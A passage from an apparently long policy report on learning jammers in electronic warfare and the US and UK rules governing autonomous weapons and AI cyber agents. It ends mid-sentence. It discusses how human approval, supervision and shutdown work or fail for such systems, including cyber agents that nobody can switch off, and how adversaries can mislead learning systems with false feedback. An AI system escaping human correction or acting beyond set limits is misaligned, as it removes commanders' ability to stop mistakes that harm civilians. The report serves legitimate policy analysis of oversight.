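Amuru and colleagues measured learning by "regret", the reward the jammer loses by not knowing the best choice from the start. If the best choice earns an average of μ* per attempt, and the choice at attempt t earns an average of μt, the regret after n attempts is nμ* − (μ1 + μ2 + … + μn). They proved that regret grows more slowly than n under their method, so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. They also proved that small changes in power or timing produce only small changes in the error rate, so a jammer can test a few settings and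 estimate the ones in between.

A jammer that learns depends on feedback, which is easier to get from some targets than from others. Digital radios often confirm whether each packet of data has arrived, and the jammer in *Jamming Bandits* learns by overhearing those confirmations. A radar sends nothing similar, so a jammer has to infer from the radar's behaviour whether the jamming is working.

Learning can also be slow when there are many possible responses, as *Linear Jamming Bandits* (2022) points out. By Haigh's count, a single transceiver can have more than a thousand controllable settings, so a jammer cannot try every combination. The 2022 paper tries to speed up learning by using what the jammer already knows about which responses are similar.

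The radar being jammed may also be learning. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) treats a radar's choice of frequency as a series of decisions from which the radar can learn to avoid a jammer, without knowing in advance how the jammer behaves. Against such a radar, a response that worked a minute ago may stop working, and the jammer then has to start experimenting again.

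A learning jammer must sometimes experiment by transmitting responses other than the one with the highest estimated effectiveness. This matters for human control because an officer who authorises the jammer's use also authorises those experiments.

### How long human approval would take

In a hypothetical example, a jammer tries each of eight responses ten times, and each trial takes 20 milliseconds. The 80 trials take 1.6 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 400 metres. If a person has to approve every trial and needs two seconds each time, the total rises to about 162 seconds and the aircraft covers about 40 kilometres. In Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, Haigh warns that unfamiliar transmitters can be "lethal in sub-minute time frames", so with approval for each trial, a missile might well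 hit the aircraft before the jammer had finished.

A person doesn't have to approve every trial, however. Approving each of the eight responses once would cut the total to 17.6 seconds, and approving all eight together would cut it to 3.6 seconds. If an officer approved the list before take-off, there would be no delay. An officer can't do this for a jammer that composes new waveforms in flight, because there is no list to approve in advance.

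The crew still decides whether to release the jammer and when to stop using it, although the jammer may complete 80 trials before anyone tries to switch it off. Planners can restrict what the jammer can choose from by fixing the permitted techniques, frequencies and power. During the operation, the machine decides how to change its method.

Who chooses the target is less clear. With a library, planners decide beforehand which radars the jammer will respond to, but a cognitive jammer may itself classify an unfamiliar signal as a threat and act on it. People would then choose an area and a kind of target, and the system would pick the individual transmitter. Planners could prevent this by letting the jammer learn only how to jam radars they have named, but it would then be useless against a radar they did not know about.

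### ARC, BLADE and the plan to reprogram in flight

In 2010 DARPA started Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), which dealt with radio communications, including the signals that set off roadside bombs. In 2012 it started Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), which dealt with radars. DARPA's *BLADE* describes the first programme's aim as moving from countermeasures that people develop in a laboratory to ones that a system develops in the field.

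BLADE reached flight tests in 2016. Its learning software ran on Raytheon equipment aboard a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft (ExecutiveBiz, *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System*, 2016). Lockheed Martin (2016), which developed the system, claimed that it had detected, characterised and countered advanced radio threats "in minutes, not months". That would be much faster than the laboratory method, but minutes may still be too long for an aircraft under attack.

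The main public claim about ARC comes from another contractor, BAE Systems. Its *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) reported that the company had countered advanced threats in a "closed-loop test environment", meaning that the simulated threat reacted to the jamming. The next phase, which brought the value of the company's contract to $35.5 million, was to use the most advanced radars in the American inventory. The company's *New Intelligent EW System to Counter Evolving Radar Threats* (2014) had projected live flight tests and final implementation by 2018.

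That date seems to have been optimistic. *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (Military and Aerospace Electronics, December 2025) reported that some cognitive tools were in testing, but that full integration and operational use "has not happened yet". A trade magazine might not know about secret systems. Paul Tilghman, who managed both programmes at DARPA, declined to discuss schedules or test methods because the subject was sensitive, according to AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*.

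RAND's study helps to explain the delay. Vedula and colleagues examined four technologies that aircraft would need to reprogram themselves in flight: learning software, usable data, flight software that engineers can change piece by piece, and powerful onboard computers. Data may be the hardest to get. Recordings of signals are often of poor quality, arrive late and lack labels showing which transmitter produced them. Developers can train face recognition software on huge collections of labelled photographs, but nobody has an equivalent collection of enemy radar signals from combat. Vedula and colleagues placed cognitive systems in the middle of the maturity scale because no one had yet trained the algorithms on enough real data.

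They recommended starting with less dangerous work. Cognitive software could first search stored recordings for signals analysts had missed, then help the crews of specialised aircraft such as the RC-135 Rivet Joint, which collects electronic intelligence. Fighters would record the signals they met on every flight so engineers could train the software on them. Learning in a fighter during combat would come last. This order would give analysts time to check the software's conclusions before any aircraft relied on them.

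### What American forces have now

In 2024 the US Air Force gave Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a Texas contractor, $6.4 million to develop algorithms that pick out and group the pulses of unknown radars. SwRI's web page *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* advertises much broader capabilities, including "adaptive, novel responses to emerging threats". But the contract work that Military and Aerospace Electronics describes is mostly separating and classifying signals, so a person could still choose every response.

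Adaptive systems are further along than cognitive ones, and Vedula and colleagues suggest adopting them while the cognitive ones mature. They single out Angry Kitten, a jammer that the Georgia Tech Research Institute began developing in 2012 to imitate enemy equipment. Its programming language could in principle let engineers write one set of instructions for many kinds of aircraft.

The US Army has been introducing the Terrestrial Layer System Manpack, a jammer that soldiers can carry, on a limited scale since 2024. It surveys the spectrum, finds the direction signals come from and carries out electronic attack. The Army expects to deploy it fully by 2028. VMEWS, a system for vehicles, uses AI and data analysis to speed up reprogramming. A larger jamming pod for the Gray Eagle drone had no clear deployment date at the end of 2025. Military and Aerospace Electronics cites these programmes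 to show that traditional designs are still important, and doesn't describe any of them as learning during a mission.

Companies have gone further in simulations. *Autonomous Electronic Warfare Integration Demonstrated in Simulation* (Widdows, 2026) reports that L3Harris and Shield AI connected a system for managing the radio spectrum to software that flies drones, using real hardware in a simulated environment. According to *L3Harris and Shield AI demonstrate autonomous electronic warfare integration*, the drones could detect, analyse and respond to electronic threats "without human intervention", though this is the companies' claim about their own demonstration. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but a simulated enemy reacts only in ways that its programmers thought of.

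### StormShroud

Britain's Royal Air Force brought a jamming drone called StormShroud into service in May 2025. It is a Tekever AR3, a small aircraft with a wingspan of 3.5 metres, fitted with a jammer called BriteStorm. It flies ahead of Typhoon and F-35B fighters to jam radars that might detect them. FlightGlobal reported an initial order of 24 drones.

The RAF calls StormShroud an "autonomous collaborative platform", which suggests more independence than its published abilities do. Leonardo, which makes its BriteStorm jammer, explains that operators can use data from one flight to update the jammer for the next (Leonardo, 2025). This is a faster version of the library method. Shephard Media's *StormShroud enters service with UK RAF to suppress enemy air defences* describes BriteStorm as evaluating the threats around it and choosing the most relevant countermeasure. A jammer can make that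 choice without learning, and Leonardo does not claim in its announcement that BriteStorm retrains itself in flight.

The countermeasures range from noise to deception. Leonardo claims that its BriteStorm jammer can create dozens of realistic "ghost" fighter jets (The Defense Post, *Leonardo Unveils BriteStorm Drone-Mounted Electronic Warfare Tech*, 2024). Jammers of this type record the radar's pulses and send back altered copies, which show up on the radar as aircraft that aren't there.

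StormShroud first flew in service in June 2025, at the Spadeadam range in northern England, and several of the drones flew together over Salisbury Plain that December. The RAF's *StormShroud Takes Flight* reports that work on "advanced autonomy" has begun, but does not specify whether this concerns the flying, the jamming or both.

The drone went from an endorsed urgent requirement to delivery in about a year. The RAF's *StormShroud arrival marks the future of UK Air Combat Power* calls it one of the service's first "high-risk capabilities", for which the RAF accepts a "risk-aware approach to assurance" to save time and money. That may be reasonable for a cheap drone whose jammer uses responses that people have programmed. If the RAF later lets the jammer learn in flight, the jammer would need more testing, because its behaviour could change after the tests.

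### Ukraine

Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other constantly, but there is little public evidence that either side has a jammer that learns during a mission. *FTCN Replay* (2026), in the electronic warfare trade journal JED, mentions reports that Ukrainian forces hijacked Russian jamming signals to target command centres, but does not indicate that AI was involved. Russian accounts say a command system called Bylina uses AI to direct jamming units, which is different from a jammer that learns on its own. AI's role has been clearer in drones that can continue towards a target after jamming has cut the operator's link.

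The war has still influenced other countries' programmes. The RAF drew on lessons from Ukraine in developing StormShroud, and chose an aircraft that had already performed well there. Haigh presents the speed of Ukrainian innovation as a model for the United States. So far, though, the war provides stronger evidence that people can modify their equipment quickly than that the equipment can adapt on its own.

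### How jamming goes wrong

Misidentification is an old problem, and learning could reduce it or make it worse. A receiver may catch only part of a pulse, or confuse two similar transmitters. Vedula and colleagues call such mistakes uncommon "but far from rare", and hope that cognitive software will resolve some of them. An enemy can also plant decoys that transmit like real radars. A jammer with a fixed library wastes effort on a decoy, while a learning jammer might also learn the wrong response from the decoy's reaction and use it against the real radar.

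Civilian signals are harder to avoid than they used to be. Phone companies want more of the spectrum, and engineers have designed ways for radars and communications networks to share the same frequencies. If a military radar imitates a commercial signal, the jammer can mistakenly ignore the radar, which endangers the aircraft, or jam a real commercial network, which may carry emergency calls.

Jammers also interfere with their own side. Vedula and colleagues cite a trade report that electronic warfare equipment has been known to block the radios of the aircraft carrying it. A learning jammer could make this worse if its score counts only the effect on the enemy. It would count a response that blocks both an enemy radar and a friendly radio as a success, and would repeat it. Engineers can include a penalty for such interference in the score, but it works only if the jammer can detect the harm.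 Forbidding certain frequencies is safer, provided planners know which ones their own forces and nearby civilians use.

Sometimes a jammer cannot tell whether it has worked. If a radar goes quiet, the jamming may have succeeded, or the operators may have switched the radar off to hide from a missile. The operators might also keep transmitting normally while jamming ruins their radar picture. A satellite navigation receiver sends out no signal, so a jammer gets no direct feedback from it. Haigh told JED that armed forces have historically been weak at checking whether their actions have the intended effect. This is a serious weakness for a learning system, because what it learns depends on that check.

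An enemy could exploit a jammer's dependence on observed reactions by feeding it misleading ones. Haigh accepts that no system is foolproof against manipulation. Her example, reported in JED, is a 2017 study in which researchers fooled a sign-recognition model by putting sticky notes on stop signs. She recommends training on more varied data. This would help against tricks that resemble the training examples, but a capable opponent will look for tricks the data doesn't cover.

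### Should the jammer learn in the field?

Tilghman argued that electronic warfare is a good place to give AI more freedom. He told AFCEA that a jammer is not a lethal system and that an operator or the system itself can correct a bad decision almost at once. He accepted full autonomy "within the right constrained profile". The US directive on autonomous weapons makes a similar distinction for some forms of electronic attack. Tilghman's argument is persuasive for a jammer over open sea that tries the wrong response for a fifth of a second. It is weaker near a city or an airport, where the jammer may block an emergency call and the mistake may go uncorrected because nobody on the aircraft notices it.

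Haigh argues for learning because a system with fixed responses may go on repeating one that has already failed. "I don't want my EW system to be an idiot," she told JED. She also objects to people who say they will never let AI make decisions in the field, and points out that the Kalman filter, a long-established algorithm for estimating quantities from noisy measurements, is a form of machine learning. That is a fair objection to a blanket refusal. But a Kalman filter updates an estimate using equations that engineers have already fixed, whereas a cognitive jammer may settle on a new way of attacking, so an air force that accepts the filter is not committed to accepting the jammer.

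The main objection concerns testing. Vedula and colleagues observe that two aircraft with identical software could learn different things on different flights, so that one classes a transmitter as a threat and the other does not. Sharing data within a formation should reduce such differences, but the aircraft may not always be able to communicate. Tests can also mislead if engineers use their own equipment to imitate an enemy radar, because the system may learn to recognise small flaws in that equipment. It would then do well on the test range and badly against the real radar.

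In her textbook, which Vedula and colleagues quote, Haigh acknowledges that traditional ways of checking software have not caught up with systems that learn. She proposes testing how a system learns as well as the knowledge it starts with. Testers would confront it with surprises and measure how quickly it adjusts, how much data it needs, whether it remains stable and how well it estimates its own confidence. She also advises adding cognitive abilities in small steps, so that engineers can find faults in each one before adding the next one.

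Testing the learning process makes sense because the version of the jammer that will fight does not exist when the tests take place. But no set of tests can include every surprise, so good results show only that the system usually learns well. Engineers can reduce the remaining risk by fixing the forbidden frequencies, maximum power, permitted area and time limit, and keeping these limits separate from the part that learns. Testers can check the limits with ordinary tests because they stay the same throughout the mission. Once the aircraft land, ground staff can examine what each jammer has learned before copying it to the rest of the fleet.

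## What US rules require, and the exemption for cyber weapons

Each armed force's rules determine whether its weapons must have such limits built in. In the United States the main rule is Directive 3000.09, an order from the Pentagon's leadership that binds the whole department. American officials cite it as evidence that people control the country's weapons. But the directive does not apply to autonomous cyber weapons, and it exempts most autonomous jammers from its toughest check.

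A working group led by Paul Scharre, who is now at the think tank CNAS, drafted the original policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). In January 2023 the department replaced it with the latest public edition, also titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, called this the first major update of the policy, though Breaking Defense reported that the new edition's nine extra pages put no major new limits on what the armed forces could develop.

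### What the directive requires

The central requirement in both editions is that designers build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Neither edition defines which levels are appropriate.

There is a reasonable case for leaving this open. A ship's gun may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a drone may search for tanks for hours, so a single rule would suit one of them badly. But the Pentagon judges its own compliance, and without a stated minimum it is hard for outsiders to show that a weapon falls short. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

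A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Testers must try it against realistic opponents who adapt. Operators need a display they can understand, feedback on what the system is doing and a clear way to switch its functions on and off. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software on new data.

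The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a given model do not. A missile that an operator sends against one tank column is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself and times its own attack. The same missile counts as autonomous if the operator sends it to look for any tank of a given model.

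A weapon can meet these definitions without using AI or machine learning. The radar-hunting Harpy drone is autonomous under them, and McFarland's hypothetical weapon against databases would be too if the directive covered cyber weapons.

### Senior review

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the weapon goes into service. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree to the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official.

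At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps to limits of time and place, and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. They also look at the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they check that tests have confirmed that the design works, that operators have the training they need, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could make it fail. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

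Four kinds of system do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard, by attacking incoming equipment
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The review also starts fairly late and doesn't cover early research, because formal development begins only after engineers have finished a preliminary design. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense this at the time and added that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. A prototype does need approval before troops use it in operations.

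The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense's 2012 edition did not allow such a waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause lacks that exception, but another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

It is unclear how much the senior review has restrained developers. According to Human Rights Watch, no system was known to have gone through it by 2019. Developers may not have needed the review, either because they kept people selecting the targets or because they stayed within the exemptions.

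### A human in the loop is not a requirement

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that, under Directive 3000.09, an operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities.

Neither edition of the directive contains the phrase. Both define weapons that select and attack targets with no further human input and set out how officials can approve them, so neither prohibits such weapons.

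The official may have meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon and answers for the result. NOTUS also quotes the official as placing responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. That claim about accountability is compatible with the directive, but a person can be accountable for an attack without having approved the target.

The directive doesn't require a human on the loop in every case. Supervision is a condition of the exemptions for defensive weapons, but the senior officials can still approve an unsupervised weapon for service. When such a weapon reaches the limits of its mission, it may stop without human input.

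The 2012 edition prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from selecting its own targets when its communications failed. This mattered because jamming is an obvious way to cause such a failure. The 2023 edition has no equivalent rule. A drone designed to pick new targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and generally need senior review, but officials can approve it.

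Even a strict requirement for human approval might not give people control over decisions that AI has helped to make. Witnesses told Congress in September that approval might not be enough, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### The cyber exemption

The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems excluded autonomous and semi-autonomous "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". A 2017 amendment kept that wording. The 2023 edition excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", the US military's term for software or equipment that creates effects in or through computer networks.

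The 2012 and 2023 wordings probably exclude almost the same weapons, but the first depended on the kind of operation and the second on the kind of tool. The difference could matter where cyber and electronic warfare overlap. Suppose an aircraft transmits a signal that plants malicious code in a radar's computer. Under the 2012 wording, officials would have had to decide whether this was a cyberspace operation or electronic attack. Under the 2023 wording, they could exempt the code as a cyberspace capability while the directive still applied to the jammer used alongside it.

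Neither edition gives a reason for leaving cyber weapons out. The most likely reason is that cyber operations have their own officials and approval procedures, and a policy that covered them would have needed agreement from many more offices. Some of the directive's tests are also hard to apply to networks. Reviewers can check that a missile stays within a certain area, but an agent attacking one army's computers might pass through servers in several countries.

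These are good reasons to write a separate rule for cyber weapons, but weaker reasons to have no public rule on autonomy in them, and there appears to be none. A commander who approves a cyber operation considers one target at one time, while officials who review a weapon consider how it is built and what it might do wherever troops use it. Weapon review matters more for an AI agent than for a script because no one can list the agent's actions in advance.

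Several of the directive's requirements would carry over easily to cyber weapons. The rules could require a cyber agent to stop when it can't finish its task within its limits. They could also require its designers to account for risks to systems that aren't targets, such as the American water utility in Hyrum Anderson's example. A substantial change to the agent's algorithms, such as a different language model, could require a new review.

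The exemption covers ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned attack software. Its agents would fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon if soldiers set its triggers to describe a type of system rather than particular machines. But because the agents are cyberspace capabilities, the directive does not require senior officials to review them, or the Army to show that they allow appropriate levels of human judgment. The law of war still applies, and other rules, including secret ones, may apply too.

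If the Pentagon deleted the exemption for cyber weapons, a cyber agent would have to meet the directive's standard on human judgement and its testing requirements, but it might still not need review by the three senior officials. The directive already excuses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment from that review, and software that disables a military computer arguably fits that description. An agent built to cause an explosion or endanger people would more clearly need review. To require senior review of most attack agents, the Pentagon would need to change both the cyber exemption and the clause on non-lethal force.

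Some critics object more broadly that the directive covers only weapon systems, which can leave out software that finds and recommends targets for other weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The proposal is about targeting software, but it would also suit cyber operations, in which planning tools, agents and attack code may come from different programmes.

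### Electronic attack

The directive exempts cyber weapons but covers non-kinetic force, meaning force that does not work through impact or explosion. An autonomous jammer that counts as a weapon system therefore has to meet the standard on human judgement and go through testing, though it usually does not need senior review.

Under the 2012 edition, autonomous weapons that used non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment needed only ordinary approval, and the text gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. The 2023 edition keeps this exemption but drops the example, along with the 2012 definition of electronic attack. The Department of Defense did not explain the change. The rest of the clause is almost unchanged, so the department probably did not mean to require senior review for jammers.

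The words "some forms" mattered because the 2012 definition was broad enough to include weapons that home in on radar transmissions, and attacks on people as well as equipment. To qualify for the exemption, a system must be non-lethal and non-kinetic, and it must target equipment. A learning jammer that blinds an air-defence radar meets all three conditions. A Harpy does not, because it explodes, and neither does a microwave weapon aimed at a crowd, because its targets are people.

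Other cases are less clear. A jammer that blocks an aircraft's satellite navigation attacks equipment, but the crew could die if they fly into a mountain. The exemption depends on how forces intend to use a weapon, so the jammer's makers could argue that it qualifies, and an accident would not show that they had broken the rule.

It can also be unclear whether the directive covers a jammer. The directive does not apply to "unarmed platforms", and the 2023 edition leaves the definition of a weapon system to the Pentagon's dictionary. A drone that carries only a jammer, such as the RAF's StormShroud, might count as armed or unarmed depending on whether officials regard the jammer as a weapon. The 2012 edition was clearer, since its mention of electronic attack showed that some jammers were weapons.

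Developers who rely on the exemption should record their reasons before formal development and again before the jammer enters service. If a commander later wants to use the jammer in a way the exemption doesn't cover, such as against people, the senior officials must approve that use. These are useful safeguards, although the records are internal.

The exemption was easy to defend in 2012, because jammers had chosen their responses from preset libraries for decades and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not realistically have reviewed every new library. It is harder to defend for a jammer that composes new signals during a flight, but it still applies.

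The directive's testing rules create a separate difficulty for learning jammers. After a weapon's first operational tests, any change to it must go through appropriate testing to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon's testing chief can also require tests of each new "operating state". A jammer that retrains itself in the air changes between transmissions, when nobody can test it. Testers could perhaps satisfy the rule by approving the learning method and the fixed limits around it, but the directive does not specify whether that is enough.

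### The AI ethical principles

In February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five principles for the department's use of AI, which the 2023 directive repeats in full. AI must be "responsible", meaning staff use appropriate judgement and stay answerable for what it does. It must be "equitable", with steps to reduce unintended bias, and "traceable", so that the people concerned understand how it works. A "reliable" system has defined uses and passes tests for them. A "governable" system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

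The principles refer to the department's AI capabilities in general, so they should apply to a cyber agent even though the directive does not. The requirement to be governable would be the hardest for such an agent to meet. On a network with no outside connection, nobody can switch the agent off, so it would have to recognise its own bad behaviour. But the principles do not list officials who must approve an AI system outside the directive, and they do not cover a scripted cyber weapon that uses no AI.

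| Rule | Cyber agent | Learning jammer used against radars | Armed drone that selects its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Does not apply | Applies if the jammer counts as a weapon system | Applies |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Not under the directive | Required | Required |
| The directive's testing rules | Do not apply | Apply | Apply |
| Senior review | No | No | Yes, except for some defensive uses or with a waiver |
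| 2020 AI ethical principles | Apply as general policy | Apply | Apply |
| A person must approve each attack | Not under these rules | Not under these rules | Not under these rules |

The principles appear to remain in force, at least for weapons under the directive, because the department has not publicly replaced the edition that contains them, but their future is less certain. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster adoption of AI, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* took the order to imply that the department would reassess earlier restraints. In June a presidential memorandum directed the department to align its AI policies with new priorities.

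### NSPM-11 and the missing revision

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the "Secretary of War" 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. According to the Congressional Research Service, "Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Defense Department since September 2025.

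The 2012 edition of the directive would have expired if the department had not renewed it or certified it as current within five years, so CSIS was not quite right to describe the yearly review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. But a yearly review suits fast-changing technology such as AI agents much better than a five-year deadline does.

The memorandum gives little guidance on what the new directive should contain. It says the update should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. It contains no instruction to keep the standard on human judgement, to require a human in the loop, or to keep or remove the cyber exemption. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it.

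NSPM-11 requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This condition applies more widely than the directive, covering cyber agents and learning jammers as well as armed drones. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

That definition is closest to a human on the loop, since it requires monitoring but not prior approval. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent cut off from its operators would still have difficulty meeting it. The Army might argue that the agent's built-in stopping rules count as corrective action, or that soldiers can correct the next version after seeing what this one did. The memorandum does not specify how soon the correction must happen, and it gives no one outside the government a right to enforce its terms.

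Further rules may be secret. The memorandum ordered a classified annex within 90 days and, within 120 days, standard methods for testing national security AI. Officials would publish those methods only "where appropriate". The memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on the subject, and required agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling AI systems that troops depend on.

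The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, worried that the Pentagon would rewrite its rules before thinking through the consequences. Horowitz was less worried about the directive and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first. His argument has some force because commanders do not want weapons that fail, but a reliable weapon can still leave people very little say in what it attacks.

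The 90 days ended in September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week. By early December 2026, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revised directive. It may have missed the deadline or kept the new text internal. The 2023 edition is therefore still the latest public version, and it exempts cyber weapons.

The Pentagon is reorganising its forces around autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a memo of 30 November contains plans for a new four-star command to begin operating by October 2027. Its mission is to build and sustain uncrewed systems on a large scale, so it may become one of the main users of whatever directive emerges. The mission statement in the memo does not mention cyber weapons.

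### The revised targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Doctrine guides how forces plan and fight, whereas the directive governs how the department develops, approves and uses weapons. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) says the new doctrine opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. The article summarises a report by Bloomberg, which had seen internal documents.

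The most important reported change is that commanders move from starting strikes to monitoring strikes that AI starts. They watch for civilians and can veto an attack, sometimes with only seconds to do so. This description comes from *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, technology company SoftwareSeni's account of the Bloomberg story of 25 June.

The same account describes the commander as supervising "AI-generated target recommendations", which is a different arrangement. A commander who must approve each recommendation is in the loop, while one who can only veto an attack that AI has started is on the loop, and that attack goes ahead if the commander is distracted, unsure or too slow. The Pentagon has not released the doctrine (the latest public edition is from 2018), so outsiders can't check which arrangement it describes or whether it allows both.

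Neither arrangement would necessarily violate Directive 3000.09, which permits weapons that act under supervision, subject to senior review where required. But if choosing when to attack is a critical decision, AI that starts attacks under a human veto would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's assurance that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions.

In June 2026, some military commanders described a more modest role for AI, telling Schogol, a reporter at Task & Purpose, that it should speed up the kill chain but not control it. The doctrine permits more than that, even if the commanders are sincere. Their view also leaves open how much faster the process can get before a human veto becomes a formality.

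Joint targeting doctrine generally covers cyber and electronic attacks as well as bombs and missiles. If the new edition, which is secret, does too, it could matter more for cyber operations than for air strikes, because the directive covers a drone that starts an attack but not a cyber agent. For a cyber agent, the doctrine might be one of the few general documents on how people and AI share the work of targeting.

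### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could replace some of this discretion with law. The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote rules on military AI into its version of the annual defence bill for 2027, the National Defense Authorization Act. According to NOTUS, the bill would forbid the armed forces to use AI in three ways:

- to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon
- to track groups or individuals in the United States whom the constitution protects
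- to plan military attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The bill would also write into law some of the directive's procedures for testing fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving such weapons, and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

If the standard were law, a defense secretary could not delete it by issuing a new edition of the directive. Horowitz supports legislation partly for this reason, and told NOTUS that Congress "could make a difference" by putting human decisions about force into law. But the senators borrowed the directive's wording without defining it, so the Pentagon would still decide which levels of judgement are appropriate. The reporting requirement would, however, give Congress more evidence to challenge those decisions.

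The provisions NOTUS describes do not mention cyber operations. The rule on planning could still cover them, because a wartime cyber-attack is a military attack in the ordinary sense, and Cyber Command wants AI to help develop targets and plan missions. The rules on testing and reporting are less likely to apply, because they build on Directive 3000.09. If the final law also uses the directive's definitions and scope, it would exempt autonomous cyber weapons, as the directive does.

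Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology might be outdated within six months. That is a reason to keep technical details out of a law that Congress revises once a year, but not a reason to avoid a simple rule on scope, such as a sentence saying that the standard on human judgement also applies to cyber weapons.

Congress had not settled the final bill by early December 2026, so it was unclear which of the committee's provisions would survive.

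## What Britain, NATO and international declarations require

Britain takes a different approach from the United States. Besides its policy on weapons, it has had a rule since 2024 for AI in almost any military system, whatever the system's purpose. NATO's principles are just as broad but much shorter. International negotiators have focused more narrowly on lethal autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate binding rules.

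### Britain's standard for weapons

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". People can meet this standard by supervising a weapon as it operates or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry says, for example, that a ship facing hypersonic missiles may need defences that fire faster than a sailor could react. It argues that requiring live supervision in such cases could restrict the forces unnecessarily.

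A British weapon can therefore attack with nobody in or on the loop, provided that someone has set suitable limits. This weakens another of the ministry's assurances, that Britain has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop any. The ministry uses the term for weapons that lack context-appropriate human involvement. A missile that finds its own target within limits set by an officer is autonomous under the American definition but may not be "fully autonomous" under the British one.

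The 2022 document is policy, so a later government could change it without passing a law. But Britain has a legal duty, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to check whether it could lawfully use any new weapon, means or method of warfare. That wording is broad enough to include attack software intended for use in war.

It is less clear whether the standard on human involvement applies to such software. An AI agent that finds and disables enemy computers arguably identifies, selects and attacks targets, and so does a jammer that picks out radars by itself. But the ministry's policy does not define "weapon", and its only example of one is physical.

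The standard also gives officers little idea of what counts as enough involvement. A member of the House of Lords asked how the ministry planned to elaborate on the standard so that officers would know which weapons and practices were acceptable (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). Two years later the ministry published much more detailed rules.

### Joint Service Publication 936

Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is an internal rulebook for the UK Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. It covers defence projects that include AI "regardless of the application domain". Staff have to follow provisions that use "must", while "should" marks recommended practice. The rulebook is not a law and gives outsiders no means of enforcing it.

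The ministry's examples of what it covers range from language models in personnel work to learning algorithms in autonomous systems. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk uses of office software. The ministry does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. The overall aim is "meaningful human control", which people exercise through involvement appropriate to the context.

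JSP 936 creates several specific duties:

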